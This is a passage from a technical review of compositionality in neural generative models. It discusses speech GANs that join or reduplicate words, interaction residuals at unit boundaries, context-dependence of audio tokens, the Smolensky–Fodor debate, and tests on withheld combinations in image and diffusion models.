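In Model 2, setting one entry to −1.5 produced "greasy" in about half of the outputs, and most of the rest were unidentifiable. Setting another entry to −8 produced "carry" after an unclear word. Combining these entries with positive entries for other words produced six word pairs, and each of the four containing "greasy" appeared in 9 or 10 of 10 outputs.

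| Output | Value for the first word | Value for the second word |
|---|---|---|
| year greasy | 4 | −6.5 |
| suit greasy | 3 | −5 |
| ask greasy | 3 | −8 |
| water greasy | 1 | −8 |
| suit carry | 7 | −12 |
| ask carry | 5 | −24 |

The pairs follow a rule in that the word with the positive value always comes first and the word with the negative value second. But ten words form 90 ordered pairs of different words, and Beguš and colleagues found only six. The values also differ from pair to pair. The value for "greasy" is −1.5 alone, −5 after "suit" and −8 after "ask", and there is no formula for predicting its value after "dark". An experimenter who can adjust two values for each pair has many chances to find a combination that works. "Semi-compositional" is therefore a fair label, but the results don't provide a fixed rule that predicts the output for a new pair.

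One also cannot infer a word's negative code from its positive one. In Model 1, the second entry stands for "year" when it is positive, but that entry and one other also give "year" when both are negative.

### Disinhibition

Beguš and colleagues propose that negative codes have an effect similar to disinhibition in the brain. In disinhibition, some neurons inhibit other inhibitory neurons, so the cells those neurons were suppressing can become active. The first layer of Models 1 and 2 produces a grid of 1,024 channels by 16 time steps, and later layers turn the time steps into sound. In the researchers' account, when the code is positive, positive weights produce speech and negative weights produce silence, because the next operation, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. A negative code multiplied by a negative weight is positive, so activity appears where a positive code would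 produce silence.

A simplified example with one channel and four time steps shows how this could join words. Suppose the entry for "year" has the weights (3, 2, −1, −2), and the entry whose negative value gives "greasy" has the weights (1, 1, −2, −2). Setting only the first entry to 1 gives (3, 2, 0, 0) after ReLU, which is speech followed by silence. Setting only the second to −1.5 gives (0, 0, 3, 3), which is silence followed by speech. If the first entry is 4 and the second is −1.5, the sum before ReLU is (10.5, 6.5, −1, −5), so ReLU removes the second word. Lowering the second entry to −6.5 gives (5.5, 1.5, 9, 5), so both words are present.

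If the real weights are like this, they would explain why the positive word comes first and why "greasy" needs a stronger value after another word. The two words would combine because they occupy different time steps, much as Bradley's conditions combine when they control separate regions of an image.

The direct evidence for disinhibition is weaker. Beguš and colleagues averaged the first layer's output in Model 1 over its channels and found that negative codes give roughly the inverse of the pattern for positive codes. But this follows almost automatically from multiplying the same weights by a negative number. The inversion does not explain why the resulting pattern sounds like "year" and not like noise. The account also does not easily explain why [0, −2, −2, −2, 0] gives "suit year" although the entry for "suit" is zero.

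One test of the proposal would be to set the negative weights of the relevant entries to zero and check whether the second word disappears, with an equal number of positive weights set to zero as a control. Another would be to calculate from the weights which values the untested pairs should need, and then use those values to generate the pairs. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, used a version of the model without ReLU after the first layer. If negative codes also join words in that version, the effect does not require removing negative numbers at that point.

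Beguš and colleagues suggest that brains might also join words in this way, but they call the idea highly speculative. Recordings like those in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) might eventually help test it, but a test would have to distinguish inhibitory neurons from other neurons.

### Rearranging the first layer directly

Šegedin and Beguš bypassed the code and rearranged the first layer's weights directly. In a model trained on nine words, they cut out the column of weights for one time step of "suit" and ran it through the later layers. One copy produced a vowel, but three copies side by side produced an "s" followed by a vowel. They then predicted that mixtures of this column with one from the second vowel of "greasy" would also produce an "s" followed by a vowel, and all eight possible sequences did.

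The columns' contribution thus changes with their neighbours, but Šegedin and Beguš could predict the change for new sequences. In both words an "s" comes before the vowel, so each column probably also carries information about the preceding sound. When the researchers kept only 64 channels at a time, some groups produced only the hiss of an "s" and others only a vowel. A smaller group of channels may therefore be a better unit than a whole column.

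*A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Šegedin, 2025) went further and replaced the first layer's output with random numbers. This produced almost no recognisable speech in a model with the usual 1,024 channels, but a model with only eight channels produced varied sequences of speech-like sounds that followed a pattern from training. If "s" never came directly before a vowel in the training words, the gap between an "s" and the next vowel was about 0.02 seconds longer. Bypassing the first layer did not detectably change this effect, so the later layers can apply a rule about neighbouring sounds to sequences that do not come from any word. The failure with 1,024 channels also makes the missing part of the disinhibition account more important, because an arbitrary pattern in a layer of that size does not usually produce anything that sounds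 like a word.

### Copying a syllable

A model sometimes joins a word to itself. Model 3 gave "greasy greasy" in 7 of 10 outputs for one code, and 2,753 of its 31,250 outputs in the systematic test contained a repeated word, although no training example did. Many languages change a word's meaning by repeating part of it, which is called reduplication. This requires copying, because the added syllable depends on the word. Someone who has learned that "pala" becomes "papala" and "tala" becomes "tatala" should turn "kala" into "kakala", whereas attaching a familiar syllable would give "pakala" or "takala".

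In *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Beguš (2021) trained a model on 996 recordings of one speaker saying such invented words. Words beginning with "s" occurred only in their plain form. Without labels, the model learned to use the two entries of its code for plain and reduplicated words. The code [5, 0] gave plain words in 98% of outputs, and [0, 5] gave reduplicated words in 87%.

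Beguš then moved gradually from one code to the other while keeping the random numbers fixed. In 55 of 100 such series, the output never switched between plain and reduplicated forms. In about 25 of the other 45, the rest of the word stayed the same when the output switched, and in the remainder other sounds changed too. The code therefore often adds only a syllable, but not reliably.

For the main test, Beguš found one of the random numbers that controls whether the output contains an "s", and set both this number and the reduplication code to extreme values. About 33 of 100 outputs were reduplicated words beginning with "s", such as "sesiji", a form absent from the training data. In the rest, the word either began with another consonant or was not reduplicated. If the model had only memorised a few prefixes, one would expect some outputs to attach a syllable whose consonant clearly differed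 from the word's own, but none did.

This tests a rule better than the joined words do, because the effects of the two settings and the copying rule together predict a specific new output. But the prediction held only a third of the time, and Beguš did all the transcription. A GAN trained on the same recordings without the Q-network or a code produced such forms in 1 of 100 outputs with one setting and 4 of 100 with another. Having to make the code recoverable may therefore help a generator learn a reusable operation, but the two models also differ in their inputs, and Beguš tested them at different extreme values.

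## Context effects where two units meet

In one of the word generators, a column of weights produced a different sound when it had copies of itself next to it. This could mean that the columns do not compose, or that they compose by a rule more complicated than addition. A decoder small enough to work out by hand helps to distinguish the two.

### A boundary worked out by hand

Suppose an internal state has six positions. Unit A fills positions 1 to 3 with the value 4, and unit B fills positions 4 to 6 with the value 2. The decoder averages each value with its two neighbours, using the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and treating positions beyond either end as zeros. It then subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero. To decode one unit alone, we set the other unit's positions to zero.

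| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output for A alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for A and B together | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Together minus the sum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Away from the boundary, the joint output equals the sum of the separate outputs. At positions 3 and 4 it is 1.5 and 0.5, where the sum predicts 1 and 0. The last row of the table is the interaction residual:

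R = D(A, B) − D(A, ∅) − D(∅, B) + D(∅, ∅)

Here D is the decoder and ∅ marks positions set to zero. The final term adds back the decoder's output from an empty state, which the two middle terms subtract twice. That term is zero in this example. The formula is the remainder of the rectangle rule for additive decoders, with each unit either present or absent.

A residual of 0.5 means that A and B interact, but the result is still predictable. If A has the value a and B has the value b, the outputs on either side of the boundary are

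max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b − 2) and max(0, 0.25a + 0.75b − 2)

For a = 5 and b = 3, the formulas give 2.5 and 1.5, while adding the separate outputs would give 1.75 and 0.25.

Anyone who tested B only in an empty state would see a row of zeros and conclude that it does nothing, and they would conclude the same about a unit with the value 1. Next to A, however, a value of 2 gives 1.5 and 0.5, while a value of 1 gives 1.25 and 0. No rule based only on the separate outputs can predict this difference, because those outputs are identical. Predicting it requires either the internal values or measurements of each unit beside several others.

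### What a residual can mean

One explanation for a residual is that the units do not compose. The decoder may have learned the output for each pair separately, as English speakers learn the idiom "kicked the bucket". Residuals measured on some pairs would then not help predict the residuals on others.

Alternatively, the units may compose by a regular rule that depends on the neighbouring unit. Human speech works partly this way because of coarticulation, in which the mouth prepares for one sound while still making another. Speakers often round their lips during the "s" of "soup", for example, but not during the "s" of "see". The two "s" sounds differ, but someone who knows that rounded vowels have this effect can predict how the "s" will change before other rounded vowels.

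The effect may also be a by-product of how the network processes its input. A convolutional decoder computes each output from a limited region of the internal state, its receptive field, and near a boundary this region contains both units. Padding, the values a network uses beyond the edge, has a similar effect. An encoder can also cause context effects, because a token may contain information about its old surroundings when an experimenter copies it.

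These explanations can overlap, as in the worked example, which is a by-product of averaging and also follows a regular rule. The origin of an effect still matters. Averaging creates a transition between any two different values, whatever they represent, so a blurred edge between a dog and a wall is no evidence that the network has learned anything about dogs and walls.

### Tests that separate the explanations

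Measuring the residual at different distances from the boundary can reveal where it comes from. In the worked example, the receptive field is three positions wide, so the residual can reach only one position into each unit. With two averaging layers, it could reach two. A residual beyond that limit must have another cause, such as attention or an operation that uses the average of the whole state. The effect of a rule about content need not fade with distance. For example, when a generator recoloured a whole car after a change to one door, the effect apparently followed the car's outline.

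To find out whether an effect is regular, a researcher has to fit a rule on some pairs and use it to predict others, because distance cannot show this. Suppose the researcher knows the internal values but not the decoder's weights, and measures position 3 for three pairs. The pair (4, 2) gives 1.5, (4, 4) gives 2 and (6, 2) gives 3. Raising b by 2 adds 0.5, and raising a by 2 adds 1.5, so the weights are 0.25 for b and 0.75 for a, and the constant is −2. For the unseen pair (3, 5), this rule correctly predicts 1.5, while the sum of the separate outputs is 0.25. If the units did not compose, a rule fitted this way should do no better on new pairs than guessing the average residual. The fitted pairs also have to include cases where the output reaches zero, or the researcher would miss the cut-off.

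Changing the padding tests for edge effects. If the decoder repeats the last value instead of assuming zeros, the output at position 1 rises from 1 to 2, although A has not changed. If we also cut the six positions into two rows of three and decode each with repeated edges, A alone gives 2 everywhere and B alone gives 0 everywhere. Decoding them together still gives 1.5 and 0.5 at the boundary, so the residual there is −0.5 and 0.5, instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The direction of an interaction can therefore depend on what the experimenter means by "alone". *TileGAN* avoided some of these effects by cutting off the outer positions of each tile.

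With a tokenizer, one can also decode a mixture of tokens, re-encode the result and compare the new tokens with the originals. If tokens near the boundary change, this suggests that the encoder represents the sound or image there as something other than what the original tokens stood for. But the test is informative only if tokens normally stay the same after decoding and re-encoding, and many do not.

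### The same sound with different tokens

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, measured how much context audio encoders mix into their tokens. They encoded a whole recording, then cut out a short segment and encoded it by itself. The sound in the segment was identical both times, so only the surroundings differed. Consistency accuracy is the proportion of tokens that agree:

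Acc = (1/TN) Σ_t Σ_i 1[q_i(slice, t) = q_i(whole, t)]

Here q_i is the token from codebook i, t runs over the T time steps of the segment, and i runs over N codebooks. The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

These tokenizers use several codebooks at each time step. The first gives a rough approximation of the encoder's vector, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on. The table shows the percentage of matching tokens for segments of 0.2 seconds. The last row is for a tokenizer that Liu and colleagues trained to be consistent.

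| Tokenizer | Codebook 1 | Codebook 3 | Codebook 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 74.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| DAC | 63.4 | 36.9 | 30.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 41.5 | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| FunCodec | 29.3 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| With consistency training | 96.1 | 84.8 | 57.2 |

Removing the surrounding audio changed a quarter of EnCodec's tokens even in the first codebook. Yet listeners can hardly tell apart the sounds that the two sets of tokens produce.

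For example, if the first codebook contains multiples of 10 and the second contains integers, 14.9 becomes 10 plus 5 and 15.1 becomes 20 minus 5. The tiny change replaces both tokens, but both pairs decode to 15. The values 12.4 and 12.6 share the first token, 10, but have different second tokens, 2 and 3. Later codebooks encode small remainders that also depend on every earlier choice, so they are more sensitive to small changes. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which could also be true: early codebooks carry information related to the words, while later ones carry fragile acoustic detail.

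The small change itself comes from the encoder's receptive field. For a stack of convolutional layers, its width grows according to

RF_i = RF_(i−1) + (k − 1) × S_i

where k is the number of inputs that layer i combines and S_i is the number of original samples between neighbouring inputs. In the encoder that Liu and colleagues describe, the first layer covers 7 samples and the last brings the total to 2,718. The last layer alone contributes 6 × 320 = 1,920 of these, because its inputs are 320 samples apart.

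Given these figures, the 0.2-second test seems severe. At 16,000 samples per second, the segment contains 3,200 samples and produces ten tokens per codebook. If each receptive field is centred on its token, only the two middle tokens have receptive fields that fit inside the segment. For the other eight, padding replaces some of the sound that originally surrounded the segment. A by-product of the receptive field should therefore mainly affect the ends of a segment and disappear from the middle of a long one. Liu and colleagues also tested segments of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds and reached similar conclusions, but they did not report agreement by position.

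### Making tokens less dependent on context

Narrower filters would make the tokens more consistent but, as Liu and colleagues point out, would also compress the sound less efficiently and reduce its quality. They kept the architecture and penalized any difference between the encoder's vectors for a segment alone and for the same segment in context. The penalty also covers slight changes in phase (the timing of the sound waves), which people barely hear.

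In a controlled comparison, average agreement rose from 6.9% without the penalty to 76.8% with both parts of it. The word error rate of a speech generator trained on the new tokens also fell, from 4.73% to 1.84%. Liu and colleagues argue that inconsistent tokens make the generator's task harder, because it has to predict one of several different tokens for the same sound.

Their results only partly support this explanation. The phase penalty alone barely changed agreement, from 6.9% to 7.0%, but still lowered the word error rate to 2.24%. The segment penalty alone raised agreement to 75.9% and gave a word error rate of 2.36%. Speech can therefore improve without more agreement between segments and whole recordings. The phase penalty may improve the tokens in some other way, perhaps by making them less sensitive to imperceptible changes in general.

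Later work suggests that some context effects extend well beyond the edges. *PairAlign* (2026) encoded three-second windows of speech, each starting 0.1 seconds after the last, so that neighbouring windows shared 96.7% of their sound. One tokenizer produced about 85 tokens per window. If only the replaced sound mattered, removing about three tokens at one end and adding three at the other should turn one window's list into the next, but it took 42.6 changes on average. With a second tokenizer, which generates about 25 tokens one after another, it took 17.5 changes. This is a larger share of the list, and an early change can affect every later token.

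Other evidence is less direct. *wav2tok 2.0* (2026) found low agreement between the tokens of matching words in clips of up to half a second, and attributes this to encoders that expect much more context. *StableToken* (2025) found that noise changed 13.9% of tokens near the start of a clip, 12.6% in the middle and 13.7% near the end. The paper takes this as evidence that joining separately encoded chunks is safe. But the clean and noisy versions of each clip had the same edges, so the experiment doesn't test how creating a new edge affects the tokens near it.

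Liu and colleagues describe text tokens, unlike audio tokens, as independent of context. This is nearly true, although a text tokenizer can split the same letters differently when the neighbouring letters change. *Look It Up* (2026) cites a measurement for the language model Llama 2 7B in which decoding and re-encoding changed less than 0.3% of tokens, but 33.6% of the 200-token texts contained at least one change.

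### What re-encoding can and cannot show

Audio tokens are much less stable than this, even when no tokens are swapped. In *LILAC*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2026) decoded the tokens of speech recordings and encoded the result again. Every version they tested of twelve existing tokenizers changed at least 15% of its tokens. In a smaller test on 100 recordings, 80.5% of EnCodec's tokens were unchanged, but only 10.9% of FocalCodec's and 1.7% of DAC's were.

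A swap experiment therefore needs a control with no swap. If 25% of the neighbouring tokens changed after a swap in EnCodec, 19.5 of those percentage points could be drift that would have occurred anyway. With FocalCodec, the tokenizer used in LATTE's voice-swapping experiments, drift would hide almost any effect of the swap.

A token that changes easily may also carry useful detail. In *Code Drift*, O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) shifted recordings by up to 2 milliseconds and counted how many tokens stayed the same. Tokenizers whose tokens changed more tended to preserve sound quality better over 25 rounds of encoding, which O'Reilly and colleagues link to a more precise record of phase. In tests with cut-out segments, a segment that starts between two token positions can get different tokens from the shift alone, so a fair test has to cut at a token position.

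Yi and colleagues built a tokenizer, LILAC, that removes drift altogether. Its encoder applies an invertible transform that splits the sound into a part to keep, z, and a part to discard. It rounds z to the nearest allowed values and stores them as tokens. The decoder predicts the discarded part from the tokens, puts the two parts together and inverts the transform. Encoding the result applies the same transform again, which recovers exactly the stored values of z along with the predicted part, and the encoder discards the prediction. Therefore

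E(D(c)) = c

for every valid list of tokens c, whatever the trained weights are. All 7,457 test recordings confirmed this.

This guarantee also covers lists of tokens that an experimenter has spliced together. It satisfies part of van Gelder's functional compositionality, since one can always recover the tokens from the sound. But a token may not make the same contribution everywhere, because LILAC's decoder uses neighbouring tokens to predict the discarded part, and the sound at a boundary can still change in irregular ways. A segment may also get different tokens when it is encoded without its surroundings, because the encoder's filters still cover neighbouring sound. Stability under re-encoding, independence from context and predictable composition therefore have to be tested separately.

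### A regular rule for neighbouring speech sounds

Context can affect an internal vector in an orderly way. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn from unlabelled recordings and produce a vector for each short frame of speech. Earlier work had found that subtracting the vector for "d" from the vector for "b" and adding the vector for "t" gives roughly the vector for "p". Choi and colleagues asked whether a vector from the middle of one sound also supports this arithmetic for the sounds before and after it.

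In WavLM, which had the clearest results, the arithmetic worked well for the current sound, less often for the sounds immediately next to it, and almost never for sounds two places away. The pattern was weaker in HuBERT on recordings from 95 languages absent from the networks' training data, and weak in wav2vec 2.0 on both datasets.

To find out how the vector keeps the sounds apart, Choi and colleagues computed separate directions for each position. The direction for voicing (the vibration that distinguishes "b" from "p") in the previous sound is

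v₋₁ = average vector when the previous sound is voiced − average vector when it is unvoiced

They computed v₀ in the same way for the current sound. If the two directions were the same, the network could not tell whether the current or the previous sound was voiced. Choi and colleagues report that directions for different positions are orthogonal. The vector for a frame is thus approximately a sum

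r ≈ u₋₁ + u₀ + u₊₁

with one term each for the previous, current and next sounds, in separate sets of directions.

This context effect follows a rule. The vector for "s" differs between "see" and "soup" partly because it includes a term for the next vowel. If the rule is accurate, someone moving the frame can subtract the old neighbour's term and add the new one's. *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (2024) also found that a speech network represents sounds partly independently of their neighbours. An acoustic baseline did too, however, so some of this independence comes from the sound itself. Both studies examine networks that analyse speech, so they do not show that a speech generator would turn a corrected vector into the right sound.

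### What the refused doors imply

The church generator's failure to draw doors in the sky is a much larger context effect than a blurred edge. The rectangle formula for door, wall and sky leaves a remainder the size of a whole door, so the twenty channels can't be following an additive rule that draws the same door everywhere. Padding is an unlikely cause, since the failures were not limited to the edges of the image.

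A simple threshold could still explain part of the effect. In the worked example, B produces nothing in an empty state but has a visible effect next to A. The door channels might likewise produce a weak signal that becomes visible only when the surrounding channels already favour a building. Bau and colleagues inserted doors at one fixed strength, so gradually increasing that strength in the sky could help test this explanation. A threshold would be a good explanation if a door eventually appeared, but if the image broke down before any door appeared, the later layers would more likely be suppressing doors there.

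The difference between walls and sky suggests a rule based on content, but averages for whole categories do not predict whether a door will appear at a particular spot on a particular wall. To test such a rule, one would have to fit it to some churches, perhaps using the activations around the insertion point, and then predict where doors will appear in others. Until someone does this, the failed insertions are evidence of interaction but do not settle whether the units compose predictably.

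### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Philosophers argued about context-dependent parts long before these experiments. In a late-1980s reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Smolensky asked what part of a network's state could stand for coffee. Subtracting the vector for an empty cup from the vector for a cup with coffee might leave features such as a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell and contact with porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave granules instead of a liquid. In Smolensky's view, coffee has a family of similar vectors for different contexts rather than a single vector, and a mental state has constituents only approximately.

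This subtraction is the same operation as measuring a unit's effect in one setting. The difference between the two coffee vectors is

[v(cup with coffee) − v(cup)] − [v(can with coffee) − v(can)]

which is again the remainder of the rectangle rule. With the features liquid, granules and burnt smell, coffee might be (1, 0, 1) in the cup and (0, 1, 1) in the can. The remainder is (1, −1, 0), so the contribution of coffee depends on the container. Copying the can's coffee vector into the cup would give a cup of dry granules.

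Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such constituents cannot explain systematicity. On the classical view, someone who can think about coffee in a cup can also think about coffee in a can because both thoughts contain the same part. This explanation fails if the parts are different vectors that merely resemble each other. A defender of the classical view can add that "coffee" means the same in both phrases, and that we think of liquid in one case and granules in the other because of what we know about cups and cans.

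Fodor and McLaughlin also objected to Smolensky's more exact proposal, the tensor product. This scheme multiplies a vector for each constituent by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and adds up the results. One can recover the constituents exactly if the role vectors are suitably independent. But Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the network contains only the activations of the combined state. In their view, the vectors one can extract from this state are not themselves present, so they cannot cause anything, whereas the parts of a written formula are present whenever the formula is.

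Van Gelder replied that a network may need only reliable ways to combine and recover its parts, which he called functional compositionality. Chalmers replied with an experiment, in which he trained a network to turn compressed encodings of active sentences directly into encodings of passive ones, without first unpacking the words. Smolensky maintained that constituents can explain a network's behaviour even if the individual activations cause it. Van Gelder's argument and Chalmers's experiment both allow a constituent to vary with context, as long as it varies with some regularity.

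The dispute also depends on how strictly one reads the principle of compositionality. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, distinguish a local version from a global one. In the local version, the meaning of a phrase depends only on its immediate parts and how they combine. In 14 − (2 + 3), for example, replacing (2 + 3) with 5 doesn't change the result. In the global version, a phrase can contribute something different depending on the larger expression around it. In an example Hupkes and colleagues take from Carnap, two logical truths are true in all the same circumstances, but Peter may believe only one of them, so they are interchangeable alone but not after "Peter thinks that". Likewise, the values 1 and 2 for unit B give identical outputs alone but different ones next to A.

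Hupkes and colleagues test which version a language model follows by comparing its output for a whole expression with its output when they force it to process the parts separately first. A difference shows that the model does not combine the parts locally but, as with the interaction residual, not that it lacks a rule.

A regular rule would also answer part of Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. Suppose coffee appears as a liquid in any container that people drink from and as granules in any container used for storage. The coffee vector still varies, but the function from containers to coffee vectors is the same in every thought about coffee, much as "good" contributes the same function to "good book" and "good rest". If a function worked out from cups and cans also gave the right vectors for mugs and jars, the network would have a reusable constituent, although an experimenter could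 not simply copy the coffee vector from one context to another. If the function failed for mugs and jars, the family resemblance between coffee vectors would not explain why a thinker who can think about coffee in one container can also think about it in another.

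## Training on some combinations and testing on others

Other experiments control a network's training data instead of swapping parts of the trained network. The experimenter generates training images from known factors, such as shape and colour, leaves out some combinations, and checks whether the trained model can produce them. The word generator that joined "greasy" and "suit" passed a test of this kind with only one withheld pair.

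Each individual value should still occur in training. Otherwise a model might fail to draw a purple car because it has never seen purple, and the failure would not show whether it can combine colors with objects. If the experimenter withholds combinations at random, most of them have similar combinations in the training set, while withholding a whole block leaves a larger gap. Because the test measures only outputs, some researchers have also examined or changed the networks they tested.

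### From repeated combinations to new ones

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, ran an early version of the test. They used GANs and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them. Each training image contained three handwritten digits. Of the 1,000 possible three-digit numbers, the researchers used between 10 and 160, each in many different handwritings. They then compared the numbers in the generated images with those in the training set:

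recall = (training combinations the model produces) / (all training combinations)

precision = (training combinations the model produces) / (all combinations the model produces)

If a model trained on 20 numbers produces all 20 and 5 others, its recall is 1 and its precision is 20/25, or 0.8.

Recall was very high throughout. With 10 to 20 training combinations, the models repeated them almost exactly, so precision was also high. As the number of combinations grew, precision fell because the models produced more and more new numbers. A test with coloured discs of different sizes and positions gave the same pattern. Only the number of different combinations affected the results. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters performed almost identically, and halving or doubling the number of images made no difference.

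Zhao and colleagues also used CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple coloured solids. In the smaller test, two objects could each have one of two shapes and one of two colours, which gives 16 combinations. The training images showed a torus with a cone in only one of the four colour pairs, and the model rarely produced the other three. The larger test had three shapes and three colours, which gives 81 combinations. The training images showed a cone with a cylinder in only two of the nine colour pairs, but the model produced all nine about equally often.

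The larger test has more shapes and colours than the smaller one, as well as more combinations, so the two differ in several ways. The larger test is also fairly easy, because the model only has to place two familiar objects together. A red torus, for example, appears in other training images. These models also generate images without being asked for a particular combination. If the training images reflect a rule about the world, such as that swans are not black, producing a new combination is a mistake.

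### A blob at an unseen position

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, asked for specific combinations in a much simpler setting. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw one round blob at that position. Apart from its overall brightness, the blob is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe:

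b(u, v) = g(u − x) · g(v − y)

where (u, v) is a pixel and g is a bell-shaped curve. The rule of combination is therefore multiplication, pixel by pixel.

The researchers left out from training every image with a blob in a square region, either in the centre or in a corner. Each value of x and each value of y still occurred in training. They gave x and y to the network through separate input units, so an encoder that mixed them up could not be the cause of a failure. They tried several codes, from a single active unit for each value to two units whose activity rises with x and y.

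With every code, the convolutional network largely failed in the withheld region. It could sometimes draw a blob near the edge of the region, but further in it drew several blobs at once. Networks without convolutions behaved similarly. Liang and colleagues found that the output for an unseen pair was approximately the sum of two outputs, one for x paired with a mixture of all the training values of y, and one for y paired with a mixture of all the training values of x. In effect, the network overlaid training images that matched either coordinate, although the task required matching both.

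An additive decoder would fail in much the same way. Its image for a new pair (a′, b′) would, by the rectangle rule, be the blob at (a′, b) plus the blob at (a, b′) minus the blob at (a, b), with nothing at (a′, b′). Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models are also additive on new pairs. The blob network may therefore have combined x and y by a fairly regular but incorrect rule.

### Where the separation is lost

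To find out what happened to the separate inputs, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responds to small changes in position. Let jₓ be the change in the layer's activations when x increases slightly, and let j_y be the same for y. Their factorization score is

F = 1 − |jₓ · j_y| / (|jₓ|² + |j_y|²)

The score is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5, the lowest possible value, if they are identical. For example, if increasing x moves two activations by (1, 0) and increasing y moves them by (1, 1), the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

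The score declined from layer to layer, and so did the accuracy of a linear readout of x and y. The layers also stretched and compressed the space of positions unevenly, especially in the withheld region. Moving a blob sideways and moving it up change the pixels in almost exactly perpendicular directions, so a network that drew every blob correctly would score close to 1 at its output. The task of drawing blobs therefore does not by itself explain the decline.

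Liang and colleagues suggest that the gap in the training images causes the distortion. The possible inputs fill a whole square, but the training images cover a square with a hole in it, and the layers learn to connect the two without having to keep x and y separate. The two repairs provide better evidence that losing this separation causes the failure, which the measurements alone can't show.

### Two ways to repair the blob network

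One repair changed the architecture. Each value of x and each value of y received its own learned grid, the same size as the image. This was not enough, so Liang and colleagues added penalties that simplify the grids. Any grid W can be written as a sum of patterns, each of which is a column vₙ multiplied by a row uₙᵀ:

W = Σₙ λₙ vₙ uₙᵀ

An entropy penalty pushes the network to use only a few of these patterns, and a variance penalty pushes the entries within each v and u towards a common value. With both penalties, the grids became stripe-like, and the network could draw blobs in the withheld region, even when that region was a corner.

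The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly. The variance penalty alone helped much more, but it made images at familiar positions worse. Using both worked best. The entropy penalty may have helped less because a blob, like a stripe, is a single column multiplied by a single row, so the penalty does not stop the network from storing blobs. The variance penalty favours patterns that stay constant in one direction, as a stripe does.

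For the other repair, Liang and colleagues changed only the training data, adding images of single stripes with the unused coordinate set to −1. A network trained on stripes alone drew a plus sign at the withheld positions, although it had never seen two stripes together. After training on some blobs as well, it drew proper blobs.

Training with stripes also required far fewer images. For images of N × N pixels, the number needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³ with blobs alone, but only as N with stripes. Accuracy here depends only on the position of the darkest pixel, so a plus sign counts as correct. However, the number of blob images needed for the model to generate blobs instead of plus signs also grew only in proportion to N.

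In both cases, the network came to represent x and y as separate stripes in a layer laid out like the image, and later layers can combine these stripes. Separate input units did not have this effect. The repairs are some evidence that the form of the representation matters, but they also give the network strong hints about the right parts, and no equivalent list of parts exists for training on ordinary photographs.

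### Combining and interpolating in diffusion models

Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024), trained a diffusion model on images of two crossing stripes. They left out a range of values for each coordinate, x and y, so the tests included new single values as well as new pairs. When only one coordinate was new, the model placed the familiar one correctly and the new one badly, so it could combine the coordinates but not fill in values missing from training.

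A related model helps explain this. Its directions for x and y were nearly perpendicular, but so were its directions for different values of x. The model apparently represented x = 15 and x = 17 almost as unrelated categories, which would make it hard to work out x = 16.

Adding single stripes over the full range to the training set solved the problem. Training on single stripes alone did not, because the model then drew only one of the two requested stripes. The 2025 convolutional decoder learned to cross stripes without any crossed examples, while the diffusion model needed some. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is unclear whether diffusion itself is responsible for this difference.

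### More objects than in training

In Bradley's experiments, the new combinations are scenes with more objects than any training image contained. Diffusion models learned to generate CLEVR scenes from a set of object locations, with 500,000 training images for each number of objects. The models had the same architecture but differed in how they received the locations. In one design, a 16 × 16 grid marked every object. In another, the grid marked only one object, chosen at random, even if the image contained more. A third design used a list with ten slots and put each object's coordinates in a random slot.

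The table shows the largest number of locations each model could handle. A model succeeded if it drew the requested number at least half the time and came within two of it at least 90% of the time.

| Design | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid with one object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
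| Grid with one object, local dependence enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of coordinates, local dependence enforced | not tested | 9 | not tested |

When training scenes with up to three objects were presented as a complete grid, the model could draw seven objects, and it drew exactly seven in 79% of images when asked to. When the same scenes were presented as a list, the model drew at most three.

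The limit of two for the one-object grid probably overstates what that model could do. When asked for two objects, it drew one in 33% of images, two in 38% and three in 29%. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training set, so the second location seems to have had little effect on the count. This is unsurprising, because the model had never received two locations at once, and a single mark in training could mean one, two or three objects.

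Bradley then measured how local each model's dependence on its conditions was. Removing one location from the input changes the model's estimate of the clean image, and the measure is the share of this change that occurs at the removed location itself, compared with all the requested locations:

locality = Σₖ Iₖ(own location) / Σₖ Σₗ Iₖ(location l)

Here Iₖ is the size of the change after removing location k. With four locations, a model scores 1 if each location affects only its own spot, and 4/16, or 0.25, if each affects all four spots equally.

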